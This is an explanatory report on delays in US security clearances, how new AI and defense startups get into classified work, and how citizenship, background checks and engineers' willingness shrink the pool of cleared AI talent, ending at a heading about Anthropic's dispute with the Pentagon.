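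Government-wide averages combine contractors with civil servants and large numbers of military recruits, groups whose averages ClearanceJobs says are very different. The government-wide and company figures for the last quarter of 2025 are comparable because both cover the fastest 90% of cases. Across the government, a Top Secret clearance took 205 days and a Secret one took 92. Company employees waited 22 days longer for Top Secret and 64 days longer for Secret. Recruits are probably faster to investigate because many are about 18 and have had few jobs and addresses. The company average is a better guide for a 35-year-old engineer who has worked in three countries, though that engineer should expect to wait even longer.

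### Fewer pending cases, but still a long wait

DCSA cut its backlog of pending investigations by 56% between January and the end of 2025, to about 117,000, according to an earlier edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. For the fastest 90% of high-risk investigations, the time fell from 157 days in summer 2025 to 67 in spring 2026. A later edition of the report described the fastest investigations in over a decade. But applicants at companies still wait eight months for a Top Secret clearance.

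This is largely because the backlog figure counts only investigations. Once an investigator finishes, the case leaves that count and joins the adjudicators' queue. Donna McLeod, a DCSA policy adviser, told the NISPPAC meeting in March that working through the investigations had sent a large number of cases to adjudicators. The adjudicators had a backlog of 3,000 cases at the Top Secret level and 9,000 at the Secret level. DCSA was trying to close the simple cases quickly, and McLeod expected adjudication times to improve significantly by the next quarter.

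The September averages show little sign of dramatic improvement. Adjudication takes up 52% of the wait for a Top Secret clearance and 59% for a Secret one. Even if DCSA finished every Top Secret investigation instantly, the average company applicant would still wait almost five months.

Clearing a backlog can also raise the average wait for a while, because the average counts only finished cases. Suppose adjudicators close nine cases that each took 100 days and one that took 700. The average is 160 days, but it would have been 100 if they had left the oldest case open. The council gave this effect as one reason total times stayed high in late 2025.

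The backlog has since started growing again. Requests for new investigations, including those from companies, have been higher since February 2026. The Performance Accountability Council attributed the increase partly to the military and to agencies filling urgent or seasonal jobs. It counted 98,000 pending cases in January and over 152,000 by the spring quarter, but the chart in its main report shows only 121,000 for that quarter. The larger number may include 27,000 follow-up investigations of people who already have clearances, though the council doesn't explain the difference.

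Most of this new demand's effect on total waits is probably still to come. At the average pace, a Top Secret application filed at the start of February would finish in October, so the September figures mostly cover people who applied in 2025. Engineers who applied in the summer of 2026 joined a longer queue.

### Unreliable data and late software

For years, the government underestimated how long parts of the clearance process took. GAO checked 42 timeliness statistics from 2024 and found 36 inaccurate, a third by 20% or more. It traced 30 of the errors to a mistake in DCSA's calculations.

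DCSA was supposed to exclude the 10% of cases that took longest from start to finish, then average each stage over the remaining cases. It also excluded the slowest cases at each stage, which made every stage look faster than it was. An applicant with a quick investigation but a slow adjudication could therefore count toward the investigation average but not the adjudication average. For the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, DCSA calculated an average of 28 days for initiation when the correct figure was 36. The error also made the Pentagon appear to have met a goal for contractor employees that it had missed.

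GAO examined only seven agencies during one quarter, so the 86% error rate it found may not apply to the whole government. But DCSA's mistake affected 95% of clearances and distorted reports to Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024. DCSA says it has corrected the method for data since October 2024, so the 243-day average shouldn't contain the same error.

The data may have other problems. The official definition of initiation left out the time applicants spent completing and correcting their forms, which could take up to 15 days. Officials planned to include it from fiscal year 2026, but Jones found no confirmation that they had. Jones also noticed that the council published an average of 104 days for Secret clearances in late 2025, then changed it to 92 three months later without mentioning the revision. In its 2026 recommendations, GAO wrote that the Office of the Director of National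 Intelligence, which collects the data, still had not addressed the data's reliability. The 243-day figure is the best available, but it may be off by a couple of weeks.

The computer system meant to speed up vetting is also years late. The Pentagon began developing the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) in 2016, after hackers stole sensitive records on over 22 million people from the federal personnel agency, and planned to finish in 2019. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO statement to Congress, reports that the Pentagon spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems through fiscal year 2024. The Pentagon expects to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031.

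GAO now considers the cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule. DCSA hasn't identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, or calculated the odds of finishing on time. Its officials say their method of developing software in small steps makes such a plan misleading. GAO disagrees, and the program's record supports its concern. Since April 2025, officials have postponed at least 46% of the reform milestones that depend on NBIS. The current goal is to finish development by the end of September 2027.

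The delay in NBIS matters to applicants because the system is supposed to approve simple cases automatically, leaving adjudicators more time for difficult ones. Company employees could benefit most from this change because adjudication is now the longest stage for them.

### What eight months of waiting costs

An engineer on a $200,000 salary earns about $548 a day, so 243 idle days cost the company $133,151. Waiting for a Secret clearance would cost $107,945. Benefits and lost revenue would add to both figures. If salary makes up half of what a contractor charges for an engineer's time, the contractor loses about $266,000 in billing over a 243-day wait.

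That loss gives a rough value for an existing clearance. If the engineer stays for four years, a company could pay a cleared applicant about $33,000 more each year and break even compared with leaving an uncleared one idle during the wait. Jones similarly advises employers that when a job is urgent, it is often better to recruit someone already cleared than to keep sponsoring new applicants. This fills the job for one company but doesn't increase the number of cleared engineers.

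An interim clearance also reduces the cost. If one arrived after 40 days, a hypothetical figure, the company would lose about $22,000 in salary.

Unclassified work can reduce the loss further. While waiting, an engineer could improve a drone's navigation software, train a model on commercial satellite images or build an interface with made-up data, though any testing on secret data would have to wait for the clearance. This works best at a company with commercial products or a mixture of contracts. A small firm whose only contract pays for cleared staff on a classified network may have no useful unclassified work to offer. If the engineer in the example could do productive unclassified work 60% of the time, the loss would fall to about $53,000.

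Companies can instead postpone the start date until the clearance arrives. They avoid paying an idle employee but risk losing the recruit to another job. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting process, though it gives no number.

In a simple model, a fixed share of the remaining recruits, *d*, drops out every month, so the share still waiting after *m* months is (1 − *d*)<sup>*m*</sup>. At a hypothetical dropout rate of 5% a month, only 66 of 100 recruits would remain after eight months. The table below also includes a 75-day wait, the government's future target for high-risk positions.

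| Hypothetical monthly dropout rate | Recruits lost out of 100 in 75 days | In 197 days | In 243 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| 5% | 12 | 28 | 34 |
| 10% | 23 | 49 | 57 |

A company that needs ten engineers would have to recruit about 15 at the 5% rate. Meeting the 75-day target would reduce that to 11 or 12. The rate probably isn't the same for everyone. Someone with an offer from an AI company has more reason to leave than someone with no alternative, so employers may lose some of their strongest candidates first. If so, the number of recruits lost understates the damage.

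### Delays for people who already have clearances

The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every few years. It now relies on continuous vetting, which automatically checks arrest and other records and alerts security staff to possible problems. DCSA (2026) announced in May that contractor employees would no longer need periodic reinvestigations. This removes a recurring burden, but an unresolved alert can cause a new delay.

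At the September committee meeting, Coleman of the contractor ManTech said some employees couldn't move to new positions or programs because of open alerts (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). An engineer might be able to continue on one project but not join another that urgently needs them. The average time for new clearances doesn't include this delay, and DCSA hasn't told companies how long it takes to resolve an alert.

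DCSA estimates that every 100 people in the system generate about 1.13 new alerts a quarter that call for action. Reports from the September meeting put the number of contractor employees enrolled at either 984,000 or 948,000. If they generate alerts at the same rate, there would be roughly 11,000 a quarter with either figure. Some will involve people who have already left their jobs, which DCSA says makes the alerts harder to resolve. Contractors want DCSA to ask company security officers for help sooner, since the officers usually know who still works there and how to reach them.

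The Department of Homeland Security reported an average review time of 13 days, but it classed 92% of its alerts as low-risk, so that average is a poor guide to how long DCSA takes to review a serious one. Alerts may also slow down new applicants. DCSA's follow-up investigations tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, which leaves investigators less time for other cases.

### Can vetting be faster without being less careful?

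It makes sense to vet these engineers carefully, because a single bad hire could do far more harm than a few months' delay. Someone with access to Maven's classified networks could reveal how the United States gathers intelligence or tamper with software that helps choose targets.

Continuous vetting seems to have made checks more useful as well as more frequent. By DCSA's own estimates, it detects problems an average of three years earlier for people in high-risk positions and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk ones. These estimates make sense, because under the old system an arrest could go unnoticed until the next reinvestigation. In a GAO survey, agencies named access to real-time information about their staff as the main benefit of the reforms.

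Because the government approves most applicants, the waiting costs a lot per refusal. If 100 engineers each sat idle for 243 days and the government refused two of them, the waiting would cost $13.3 million in salary, or about $6.7 million per refusal. That is a lot to spend on turning away someone with bad debts, but it would be well worth spending to stop a spy. The true cost is lower, since many applicants have something else to do while they wait. The estimate also leaves out people who never apply because they know they would fail.

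But most of those 243 days are probably spent waiting rather than vetting. An adjudicator doesn't need 126 days to read a file, so the file must spend much of that time in a queue or on hold for more information. Hiring adjudicators or approving simple cases automatically could shorten the wait without making the checks less thorough. Skipping interviews would also save time, but it would weaken security.

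DCSA hopes AI will shorten the process. In June 2026, one of its officials said AI was cutting parts of it from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The official described software that makes "little tiny decisions" and passes the results to a person. The September averages suggest that any time saved on individual tasks hasn't yet made the whole process fast. If the software mostly helps investigators, it could lengthen the adjudicators' queue, as faster investigations did in early 2026.

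Simpler automation has a longer record. In 2025, 34 agencies used a system called eVetting to approve more than 102,000 uncomplicated cases. The council estimates that this saved 4.2 million days, or about 41 days per case. Many of those cases may not have involved clearances, so the average isn't a good guide to how much time a Top Secret applicant would save. For AI tools that handle more sensitive cases, DCSA would also need to measure how often they miss something an investigator would have caught.

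## How does a new company get into classified work?

Most new companies get into classified work by joining a cleared contractor's project or by selling the military something unclassified first. A company needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance, and the sponsor normally justifies the request with a contract that requires classified access. But companies without a clearance have trouble winning such contracts. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, called this a "cyclical pattern" and acknowledged that it left the Pentagon with a limited pool of companies.

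### Why the first contract is so hard to win

Suppose a 20-person startup has software that picks out small boats in radar data, and the Navy wants something similar. The startup first has to find out exactly what the Navy needs, which may be secret. In July 2025, PEO USC, the Navy office that buys uncrewed vessels, briefed companies on two programs over two days. The briefing was aimed at companies with at least a Secret clearance, according to the office's *Liberator and Hunter Classified Industry Day*.

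Another Pentagon office, the Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate (IWTSD), lets a company without a facility clearance attend a classified briefing only if it has a signed agreement with an organization that has one. The rules, in IWTSD's *CD&I's Classified Industry Day and Associated BAA Release Delayed*, also require the two parties to sign a new agreement each year. A startup without a clearance therefore needs a cleared partner before it knows whether the work suits it.

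Some contracts also require the winner to be cleared from the first day. Boardroom Alpha reproduces a Navy order for engineering support that required a Top Secret facility clearance, and approval to store Secret material, on the day of award. Other offices will sponsor the winner for a clearance and wait for it, but an official choosing between two similar products has an obvious reason to prefer the company that can start immediately.

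A company's advantage grows once it is doing classified work. HigherGov's *Project Harbinger* describes a Navy plan to reuse existing deep-learning software in a Secret-level cloud to support submarines and patrol aircraft. HigherGov lists the notice as a justification, a document that agencies usually publish when they limit competition. Reusing working software may well be sensible, but a newcomer with a better model would have to get it into that cloud before the Navy could compare the two.

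### What the government checks

In the procedure DARPA describes for its own program, a sponsored company completes DCSA's sponsorship form, and DARPA sends it to DCSA with a DD254, which lists a contract's security requirements. DCSA then examines who owns the company and who runs it.

The industrial security rule requires the company to disclose foreign interests, including foreign owners of 5% or more of its shares, foreign lenders, noncitizen directors and large foreign customers. This can be difficult for a startup. A venture fund that owns 15% of the company may have raised money from dozens of investors, some abroad, and may not want to name them.

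A company with foreign investors can still qualify for classified work. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no right to a board seat, the board may only have to pass a resolution that bars the investor from classified information. In the strictest arrangements, a foreign owner that controls the company hands its voting rights to cleared US citizens. Few venture investors would accept that, so a startup that expects to do classified work has a reason to turn down some foreign money years in advance.

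The senior manager, the security officer, and the official responsible for insider threats each need a personal clearance at the same level as the company's, but one person can hold more than one of these posts. The security officer trains staff, keeps records, and reports changes such as a new owner or director. This work is a small overhead for Lockheed Martin, which has thousands of employees, but at a 20-person startup it may take up much of an engineer's or founder's week.

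### Rooms and networks

A company with a facility clearance may still lack a place to do classified work. To handle sensitive compartmented information (SCI), it needs an accredited room called a SCIF, built to keep out eavesdroppers and unauthorized visitors. The computers inside need separate approval. In *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*, Harper (2026) quotes Pentagon officials as saying that building fixed classified facilities "can require significant time and investment." They plan to produce about 50 mobile SCIFs for use wherever companies need them.

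Companies can also rent secure space, which Crump and McCarty present as a way to avoid the upfront and running costs of owning it. Computing can be rented too. Amazon began offering contractors a Secret-level cloud in July 2026, and one of its executives said the service would cut the time needed to set up a classified computing environment from months to days (Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026)). Amazon charges by usage, which suits a small company better than buying servers. But only cleared contractors can use the service, so a startup needs a sponsor and a clearance first.

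### Four ways in

Subcontracting is the most direct route. A large contractor with a classified project can sponsor a startup, give it a defined task and let its engineers work in an existing secure room. The startup usually gives up some revenue and much of its contact with the people who will use the software. If the large contractor later builds its own version, the startup may lose both the work and its access.

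A startup with enough money can instead buy a cleared firm, which can also bring cleared staff and a secure room. It must buy the whole firm, because the clearance belongs to the legal entity and doesn't transfer with equipment and contracts alone. DCSA then reviews the new owners, and the parent company must either get its own clearance or formally agree to stay away from the subsidiary's classified work.

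It is cheaper for a new company to build on unclassified data first. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, often awards prototype contracts within 60 to 90 days, according to DIU's *Open Pathways*. A startup could show that its software works on commercial satellite images and use the result to persuade a military office to sponsor the company.

DARPA has also tried to sponsor companies itself. Its *Bringing Classified Innovation to Defense and Government Systems (BRIDGES)* (2024) invited small firms to join a consortium that could get them cleared. Members share one contract, which gives DARPA a reason to sponsor all of them before any has won a large classified project. The program uses classified workspaces at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. DARPA has also sought software based on language models to guide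 companies through the forms.

### What engineers can't test without the data

Starting with unclassified data lets a company start work sooner, but it limits what the engineers can learn about their own software. In September 2026, DIU asked for AI software to track space and missile threats by combining live video, radar, satellite images and classified intelligence reports. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* required results within five seconds, a confidence score for each output, and reliable alerts when objects are close together and the data are poor.

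An engineer without a clearance could test the software's speed with made-up files and check that it handles missing data, as long as someone has thought of the ways data go missing. It would be much harder to learn how real intelligence reports contradict each other, what a particular radar shows in bad weather, or how an adversary disguises a launcher.

Confidence scores are especially hard to check because they depend on how common real threats are. Suppose a detector finds 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. If half the vehicles in the test images are launchers, about 98% of its alerts will be correct. If only one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher in a real operation, about 95% of the same detector's alerts will be false, and an operator who trusted the test result would be badly misled. The engineer may not be allowed to know which proportion is realistic.

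Secrecy also makes faults harder to fix. A cleared tester might report that the software missed a target but not be allowed to send the image, so the engineer has to guess the cause. The government can help by preparing unclassified copies of difficult cases or by placing a cleared company engineer with the users. DIU's request also requires companies to document their training and test data, which would help officials spot a mismatch. No public data show how often such mismatches have caused failures in military AI.

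### What AI companies said before 2023

*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis, provides the most detailed evidence on how clearances affect AI companies' decisions. Bowne identified 370 US-based firms whose products might have a military use and invited them by email or LinkedIn to take a survey, which 111 completed. Most respondents were senior executives or directors of sales, and all said they knew how their firm made business decisions. He then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers.

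In one optional question, respondents could choose any number of factors that "influence my company's decision to not engage with the Department of Defense," and 104 answered.

| Factor | Share of the 104 firms |
|---|---|
| Lengthy process | 68.27% |
| Complexity of process | 59.62% |
| Lack of communication | 43.27% |
| Lack of security/facility clearance | 41.35% |
| Rigid process | 41.35% |
| Intellectual property concerns | 34.62% |
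| Export controls | 14.42% |
| Ethical concerns | 7.69% |

The 41.35% is 43 firms. They said the lack of a clearance influenced their decision, but not necessarily that it kept them out. Asked separately which contract requirements would prevent them from working with the Pentagon, 36 of the 100 firms that answered chose a clearance. More chose giving the government unlimited rights to their software or data (55) or waiting over six months for money (54). Both questions combined personal and facility clearances, so the answers don't show which was the bigger obstacle.

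One firm said it had trouble hiring qualified people with clearances. Another said all its staff would need clearances and all its work would have to take place in a SCIF. Most firms were open to subcontracting in principle, and 86% agreed at least somewhat that they were comfortable working with a large contractor. But one complained that some of these contractors were "nearly usury" in their negotiations. Foreign ownership checks could also affect many firms, since 36% agreed at least somewhat that foreign investment and sales were critical to their success.

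In written comments, two firms described employees or applicants who refused defense work. One lost 12 candidates after telling them it had a small research contract with the Pentagon. It also had more trouble raising money from venture investors, and it closed in December 2019. The other called its employees' reluctance its "#1 issue" in defense work, and said some objected to the company taking such projects at all. Two comments are too few to show how common the problem was.

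Bowne could not draw a random sample because nobody has a full list of AI firms whose products have military uses. The firms he invited could also see his background on LinkedIn, and he was serving in the military, so firms hostile to the Pentagon may have been less likely to reply. That could help explain why 91% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that the Pentagon was an attractive customer. Bowne concluded that firms were interested in selling to the Pentagon despite the way it buys, and he blamed contract law for much of the problem.

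His research ran from 2019 to early 2023, so the percentages describe an earlier market. OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, and defense startups can offer salaries that compete with those at ordinary technology companies. Rented classified space and computing have also become easier to find, though a small AI company may still lack the sponsor it needs to use them.

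### The Bridge Program

DIU is now trying to give new companies both a sponsor and a classified place to work. Its director, Owen West, launched the Bridge Program in a memo dated August 17, 2026, according to MeriTalk. West promised that within a year DIU would open shared classified facilities nationwide, halve the time needed for security approval of software and hardware, and give young companies better access to testing. DefenseScoop's *DIU tries to transition tech to the frontlines faster* reported that by the launch, DIU had contracted for commercially owned sites in places including Texas, California and Massachusetts. In September, Nooks (2026), which runs shared classified offices, announced a four-year DIU contract to expand them across the country.

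The program is still small. DIU's *Bridge Program* describes shared sites and services in over a dozen cities, but offers the services only to companies that DIU already works with. About six weeks after the memo, West took a leave of absence to help set up a new military command, and Travis Metz took over DIU (Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*). He inherits an August 2027 deadline.

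The most important part for newcomers is DIU's plan to sponsor companies before they win a major contract. Sarah Pearson, who led the program, explained it at a conference in September (Vincent (2026), in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). A company with useful technology shares something such as its product plans and receives a low-cost prototype contract. That contract gives DIU grounds to sponsor the company, though DCSA still decides whether to clear it. DIU then holds the clearance for "north of one year," whereas DCSA can normally end a facility clearance when no contract requires it. This gives the company time to attend classified briefings, learn what the military wants and compete for larger contracts.

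The solicitation appears to have come out as CLASS ACT, short for Classified Access to Address Critical Technologies. It sought companies that could help counter uncrewed systems at sea and aimed to clear more nontraditional firms to Top Secret. Every key manager had to be a US citizen. By early December, DIU listed no open opportunities under the Bridge Program, so the first round has probably closed. DIU has not listed the winners there. The focus on countering uncrewed systems at sea leaves out most military AI companies for now.

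### How much faster, and at what risk?

DCSA has designed a faster clearance process for venture-backed startups that the Pentagon considers important. Blake Moore, the agency's chief operating officer, told the same conference that the time these companies need had fallen by a factor of five to six. He didn't say how long the process took before. A one-year process would now take 61 to 73 days, and a five-month process would take about a month. Moore also didn't say how many companies the claim covers or when DCSA starts counting.

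He gave two reasons for the improvement. DCSA now handles the requirements for facilities, personnel and infrastructure at the same time instead of one after another, and it uses AI and automation to prioritize and review cases. Doing three steps at once can cut the total time to a third at best, when all three take equally long. A five- or sixfold cut would also require DCSA to finish the longest step in roughly half the time. It may have automated some of the work, moved these startups ahead of other companies, or both. If it mainly moved them ahead, the other companies could be waiting longer.

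The executives' personal clearances make the claim harder to interpret. New Top Secret clearances for company employees take eight months on average. A startup that gets through in two months must have executives who already hold clearances, receive interim ones or get priority processing. Any of these could be reasonable, but might not work for thousands of companies.

The case for granting access faster is strong. A startup with 12 months of cash can't spend most of that time waiting, and the Pentagon may lose a useful product if the company gives up. Prescott Paulin, a Pentagon official who works with industry, said of America's adversaries, "They're not going to pause the bombing while we get compliant." Earlier access could also make the software safer, because engineers would see real data while the design was still easy to change.

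But a foreign government that wanted access to military AI might find a young company easier to infiltrate than Lockheed Martin. It could invest through a fund in a third country, or persuade an employee to copy a model. Checking ownership and personnel at the same time shouldn't weaken either check, but software that chooses which cases get a close look could miss an unusual investor that a person would have questioned. DCSA hasn't published an error rate for the faster process.

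The professional operator of a shared facility will probably run a secure room better than a founder doing it for the first time, but one breach there could expose several companies' work.

Startups also change owners more often than most contractors do. A company that passes the ownership check in March may take money from a new fund in September. It must report significant changes, but if it leaves out a foreign backer, the March check could not have caught the problem. Faster initial clearances therefore make it more important for DCSA to recheck these companies' ownership after each funding round.

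## Who is kept out by the rules, and who stays away by choice?

A startup with a sponsor, a secure room and acceptable investors still needs engineers who qualify for classified work and want to do it. The citizenship rule probably keeps out far more AI specialists than failed background checks do. Many people who could get a clearance would work on some military systems but not others, so how many are willing to help depends on what the Pentagon wants built.

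### What noncitizens can work on

The government occasionally grants noncitizens a limited access authorization, but it is a poor substitute for a clearance. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, it covers only one program or project, at Secret level or below, and ends when the project does.

A Pentagon checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025) allows non-citizens limited access only if no "cleared or clearable" citizen has the skill that the project needs. The word "clearable" makes this condition much harder to meet. Even if every cleared American expert in radar imaging is busy, a company that wants to hire a Canadian one still has to rule out Americans who could get a clearance if someone sponsored them. The checklist also forbids interim access, so the Canadian can't start while the request is pending, and it bars limited access to Top Secret material.

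Export-control law is less strict about immigration status, but it covers a great deal of unclassified technology. If an engineer in Boston shows controlled technical data to a colleague from France, the law can treat that as an export to France, even if neither of them has left the office. The rule doesn't apply if the colleague is a US person, such as a permanent resident. For anyone else, the employer may need a license, which the government can refuse.

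At a drone startup, for example, a permanent resident from India could write export-controlled navigation software without an export license. A French engineer on a work visa might need one. A US citizen born in Iran could write the software and also apply for a clearance. If the Navy ordered a classified version, only the citizen could normally stay on the project.

A company that accepts only citizens for unclassified work is stricter than export law requires. It may do this because it expects the project to become classified within a year, when it would have to replace a permanent resident who had just learned the system. Some government jobs are closed to permanent residents from the start. For example, the Mission Engineer job on USAJOBS is open only to U.S. citizens and non-citizen nationals, a small group made up mostly of people born in American Samoa.

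### How many people the citizenship rule excludes

Figures for foreign-born researchers overstate the loss, because immigrants who become citizens can hold clearances. A survey of AI professionals at US companies gives a rough figure for citizenship. Of the respondents who gave their citizenship, 81% were US citizens, according to *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

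If the same share held across the field, 190 of every 1,000 AI professionals could not get a clearance. If half of those 190 were permanent residents or refugees, which is a guess, 95 could still do export-controlled work without a license, and the other 95 might need one.

The share of noncitizens is probably higher among new graduates than the survey's 19%. The survey covered people who already had jobs at US companies, whereas many students come on temporary visas and have had no time to become citizens. Noncitizens may also have been less likely to answer questions about working for the Pentagon. To find ten citizens, an employer would have to meet 12 or 13 candidates, on average, if 19% were noncitizens, and 25 if 60% were.

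Some of this loss is temporary but can last for years. A permanent resident can usually apply for citizenship after five years, or after three if married to a citizen. Someone who finishes a doctorate at 28 and becomes a permanent resident at 33 might become a citizen at 38 or 39, and would then wait eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance. By then, the person may have spent a decade at a commercial company and have little reason to leave.

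### Relatives, passports, drugs and debt

Citizens still have to pass the background check. Adjudicators follow common guidelines, but they are supposed to weigh the whole person, so the same fact can matter more in one case than in another. Open Casebook, a collection of free legal textbooks, calls these decisions "often opaque, discretionary, and difficult to challenge." In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court confirmed that courts have only a limited role in reviewing such decisions. An engineer can contest a denial within the government, but a judge is unlikely to overrule the adjudicator's view of the risk.

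The main concern about foreign relatives is that a foreign government might pressure an engineer by threatening them or offering them favors. Adjudicators consider which country the relatives live in, how close they are to the applicant, whether they work for that government and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are. An engineer with parents in Beijing can expect harder questions than one with parents in Ottawa, even if both engineers have been citizens for 15 years.

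Dual nationality doesn't disqualify an applicant by itself, but it becomes a problem if the applicant hides it or has acted in a way that suggests a preference for the other country. Keeping an Irish passport obtained through a grandparent is much less serious than secretly doing paid work for a foreign ministry.

According to Open Casebook, drug use is a key screening factor, which reflects a broader emphasis on following rules. Drug use matters more if it is recent or frequent, or if the applicant seems likely to continue. Adjudicators apply federal law to marijuana, so state legalization is little help. An engineer in California who bought it legally last month may have more trouble than one who stopped using it three years ago. Lying about drug use on the form can hurt an applicant more than the drug use itself.

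Debt can count against a clearance applicant because someone who owes money might sell secrets, and because it can be a sign of poor judgment. Why the person fell into debt and how they handled it matter more than the amount. An engineer who owes $60,000 after an illness and keeps to a repayment plan has a good case for a clearance, unlike one who hides $20,000 in gambling losses.

Only about 2% of applications and reinvestigations end unfavorably, but the published approval rate doesn't show which of these problems leads to the most refusals.

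### People who never apply

The background check can keep out a larger share of people than its 2% refusal rate, because some people expect to fail and never apply. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 citizens who would like a cleared job, 150 don't apply because they assume they would fail over drug use, debts or relatives abroad. The other 850 apply, and the government refuses 17 of them. The refusal rate is 2%, but the process has kept out 167 people, or nearly 17% of the group. Nobody counts how many people actually stay away for these reasons.

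Some of those 150 would probably have passed. An engineer who hears that "they don't clear people with family in China" may never learn that the guidelines call for weighing each case. Employers screen people too, because a company that may have to pay an idle engineer for eight months has a reason to choose the applicant with the simplest history.

The CSET survey suggests that clearances also put off people who like the idea of defense work. When respondents were asked which downsides of Pentagon AI projects they found most compelling, people with a positive view of such projects chose clearance requirements significantly more often than people with a negative view. Only one of the 17 people in the negative group (6%) chose them. This makes sense, because someone who has already rejected military work has no reason to worry about the paperwork. Faster clearances might therefore bring in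 more people who already view the Pentagon favorably, but few who object to it.

### What engineers said they would work on

Between March and May 2020, Aiken and colleagues emailed their survey to about 4,000 people with AI skills in six US technology centers and received 160 replies, a 4% response rate. (A later summary by CSET gives 164 replies and a rate of 1.4%.) Using an invitation that didn't mention defense or national security didn't discernibly change the response rate, which is some evidence that the topic wasn't what kept people from answering. But those who didn't answer may still have different views from those who did.

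Of the respondents, 38% felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, about 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. Respondents also gave, in their own words, the best reason to do such work and the best reason not to. About 65% mentioned doing good, often for the country, as the best reason to do it, and 59% mentioned causing harm as the best reason not to.

The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read about one of five hypothetical contracts that their employer might bid for, then said how willing they would be to work on it. In one contract, the Pentagon wanted machine learning to help predict extreme weather for US disaster relief. In another, it wanted augmented-reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in combat. Two others were versions of these projects involving US allies, and the fifth was for back-office administration.

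RAND, a nonprofit that does a lot of research for the Pentagon, surveyed software engineers in 2021 and published the results in 2022. It received 1,178 replies, a response rate of 1.1%, according to CSET. The sample included people from large Silicon Valley companies, leading computer science universities and defense contractors. RAND asked how comfortable they were with various military uses of AI. CSET had asked its respondents whether they would do the work, which is a different question because people can be comfortable with a project they wouldn't join.

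| Survey | Use described | Response |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2020 | Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 86% of 21 people willing |
| CSET, 2020 | Predicting extreme weather with US allies | 81% of 26 people willing |
| CSET, 2020 | Combat headsets for US soldiers | 42% of 19 people willing |
| RAND, 2021 | AI that uses lethal force without supervision | 71% uncomfortable |

The combat figure represents eight people out of 19. Even if CSET's sample had been perfectly random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 64%. The difference between the humanitarian and combat projects is more reliable, because the gap in average willingness was statistically significant. The difference also appears in what people said they would do if their employer bid for the contract. The most common answer was to express interest in joining the weather projects, but to avoid the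 work on the headsets.

RAND's respondents drew similar distinctions. They were overwhelmingly comfortable with AI that audits financial transactions, organizes supplies or intercepts uncrewed weapons, but less comfortable with systems that were more destructive or had less human oversight. Intercepting weapons involves force, so engineers seem to object much less to defending people from an attack than to choosing whom to attack. ExecutiveGov reported that about a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses. Nearly 90% of participants nevertheless thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies.

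Some of this group's discomfort with a weapon comes from doubt about the Pentagon's competence, and pacifism usually isn't the reason. One CSET respondent worried about officials "who don't understand the potential and limits of AI." Just over 40% of those asked said a stronger commitment to safety and security would make them more willing to take a Pentagon project. Written principles alone seemed to have less effect. The Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI weeks before the survey began, but 67% of those asked were not at all familiar with them, and over half said the principles didn't change their willingness.

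Both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the use of language models on classified networks. Newer polling covers the public instead of engineers. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 US adults, reported in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. That is close to RAND's 71%, but the questions were different, and the public may not share engineers' reasons.

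### Combining eligibility and willingness

A rough calculation shows how much each filter could matter for a combat project that requires clearances. It uses CSET's citizenship and willingness figures, assumes that 10% of eligible citizens never apply because they expect to fail, and treats the filters as unrelated.

| Out of 1,000 AI professionals | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Are not citizens (19%) | 190 | 810 |
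| Never apply because they expect to fail (10%, hypothetical) | 81 | 729 |
| Apply but are refused (2%) | 15 | 714 |
| Would not work on the combat project (58%) | 414 | 300 |

The final number could be anywhere from about 160 to 460, because the willingness figure is uncertain. The ranking of the obstacles is more useful than the total. Choice removes the most people, citizenship comes second, and clearance refusals remove very few. The RAND results suggest that choice would remove far fewer people if the system intercepted drones aimed at US troops, and citizenship might then become the biggest obstacle. Low pay would shrink the pool further.

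### Google leaves Maven

The best-known refusal came in 2018, over Google's 18-month contract to work on Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter telling chief executive Sundar Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war." According to Aiken and colleagues, employees also staged a walkout and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons.

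Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* describes the protest as a setback for military AI that drew attention to how much the Pentagon relied on technology workers. But other companies took on the work, so Maven was still built. Google's engineers kept their own work out of it but gave up any say in how it was designed or tested.

Microsoft took the opposite course that year, refusing when some employees asked it to drop its bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract. Its president, Brad Smith, argued that the company owed support to the people who defend the country, and that working with the military would give it a voice in debates about responsible use. He had a point, since a company can't correct a system it has declined to work on, but the argument only works if the company is prepared to object once it has the contract.

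### Anthropic refuses "any lawful use"

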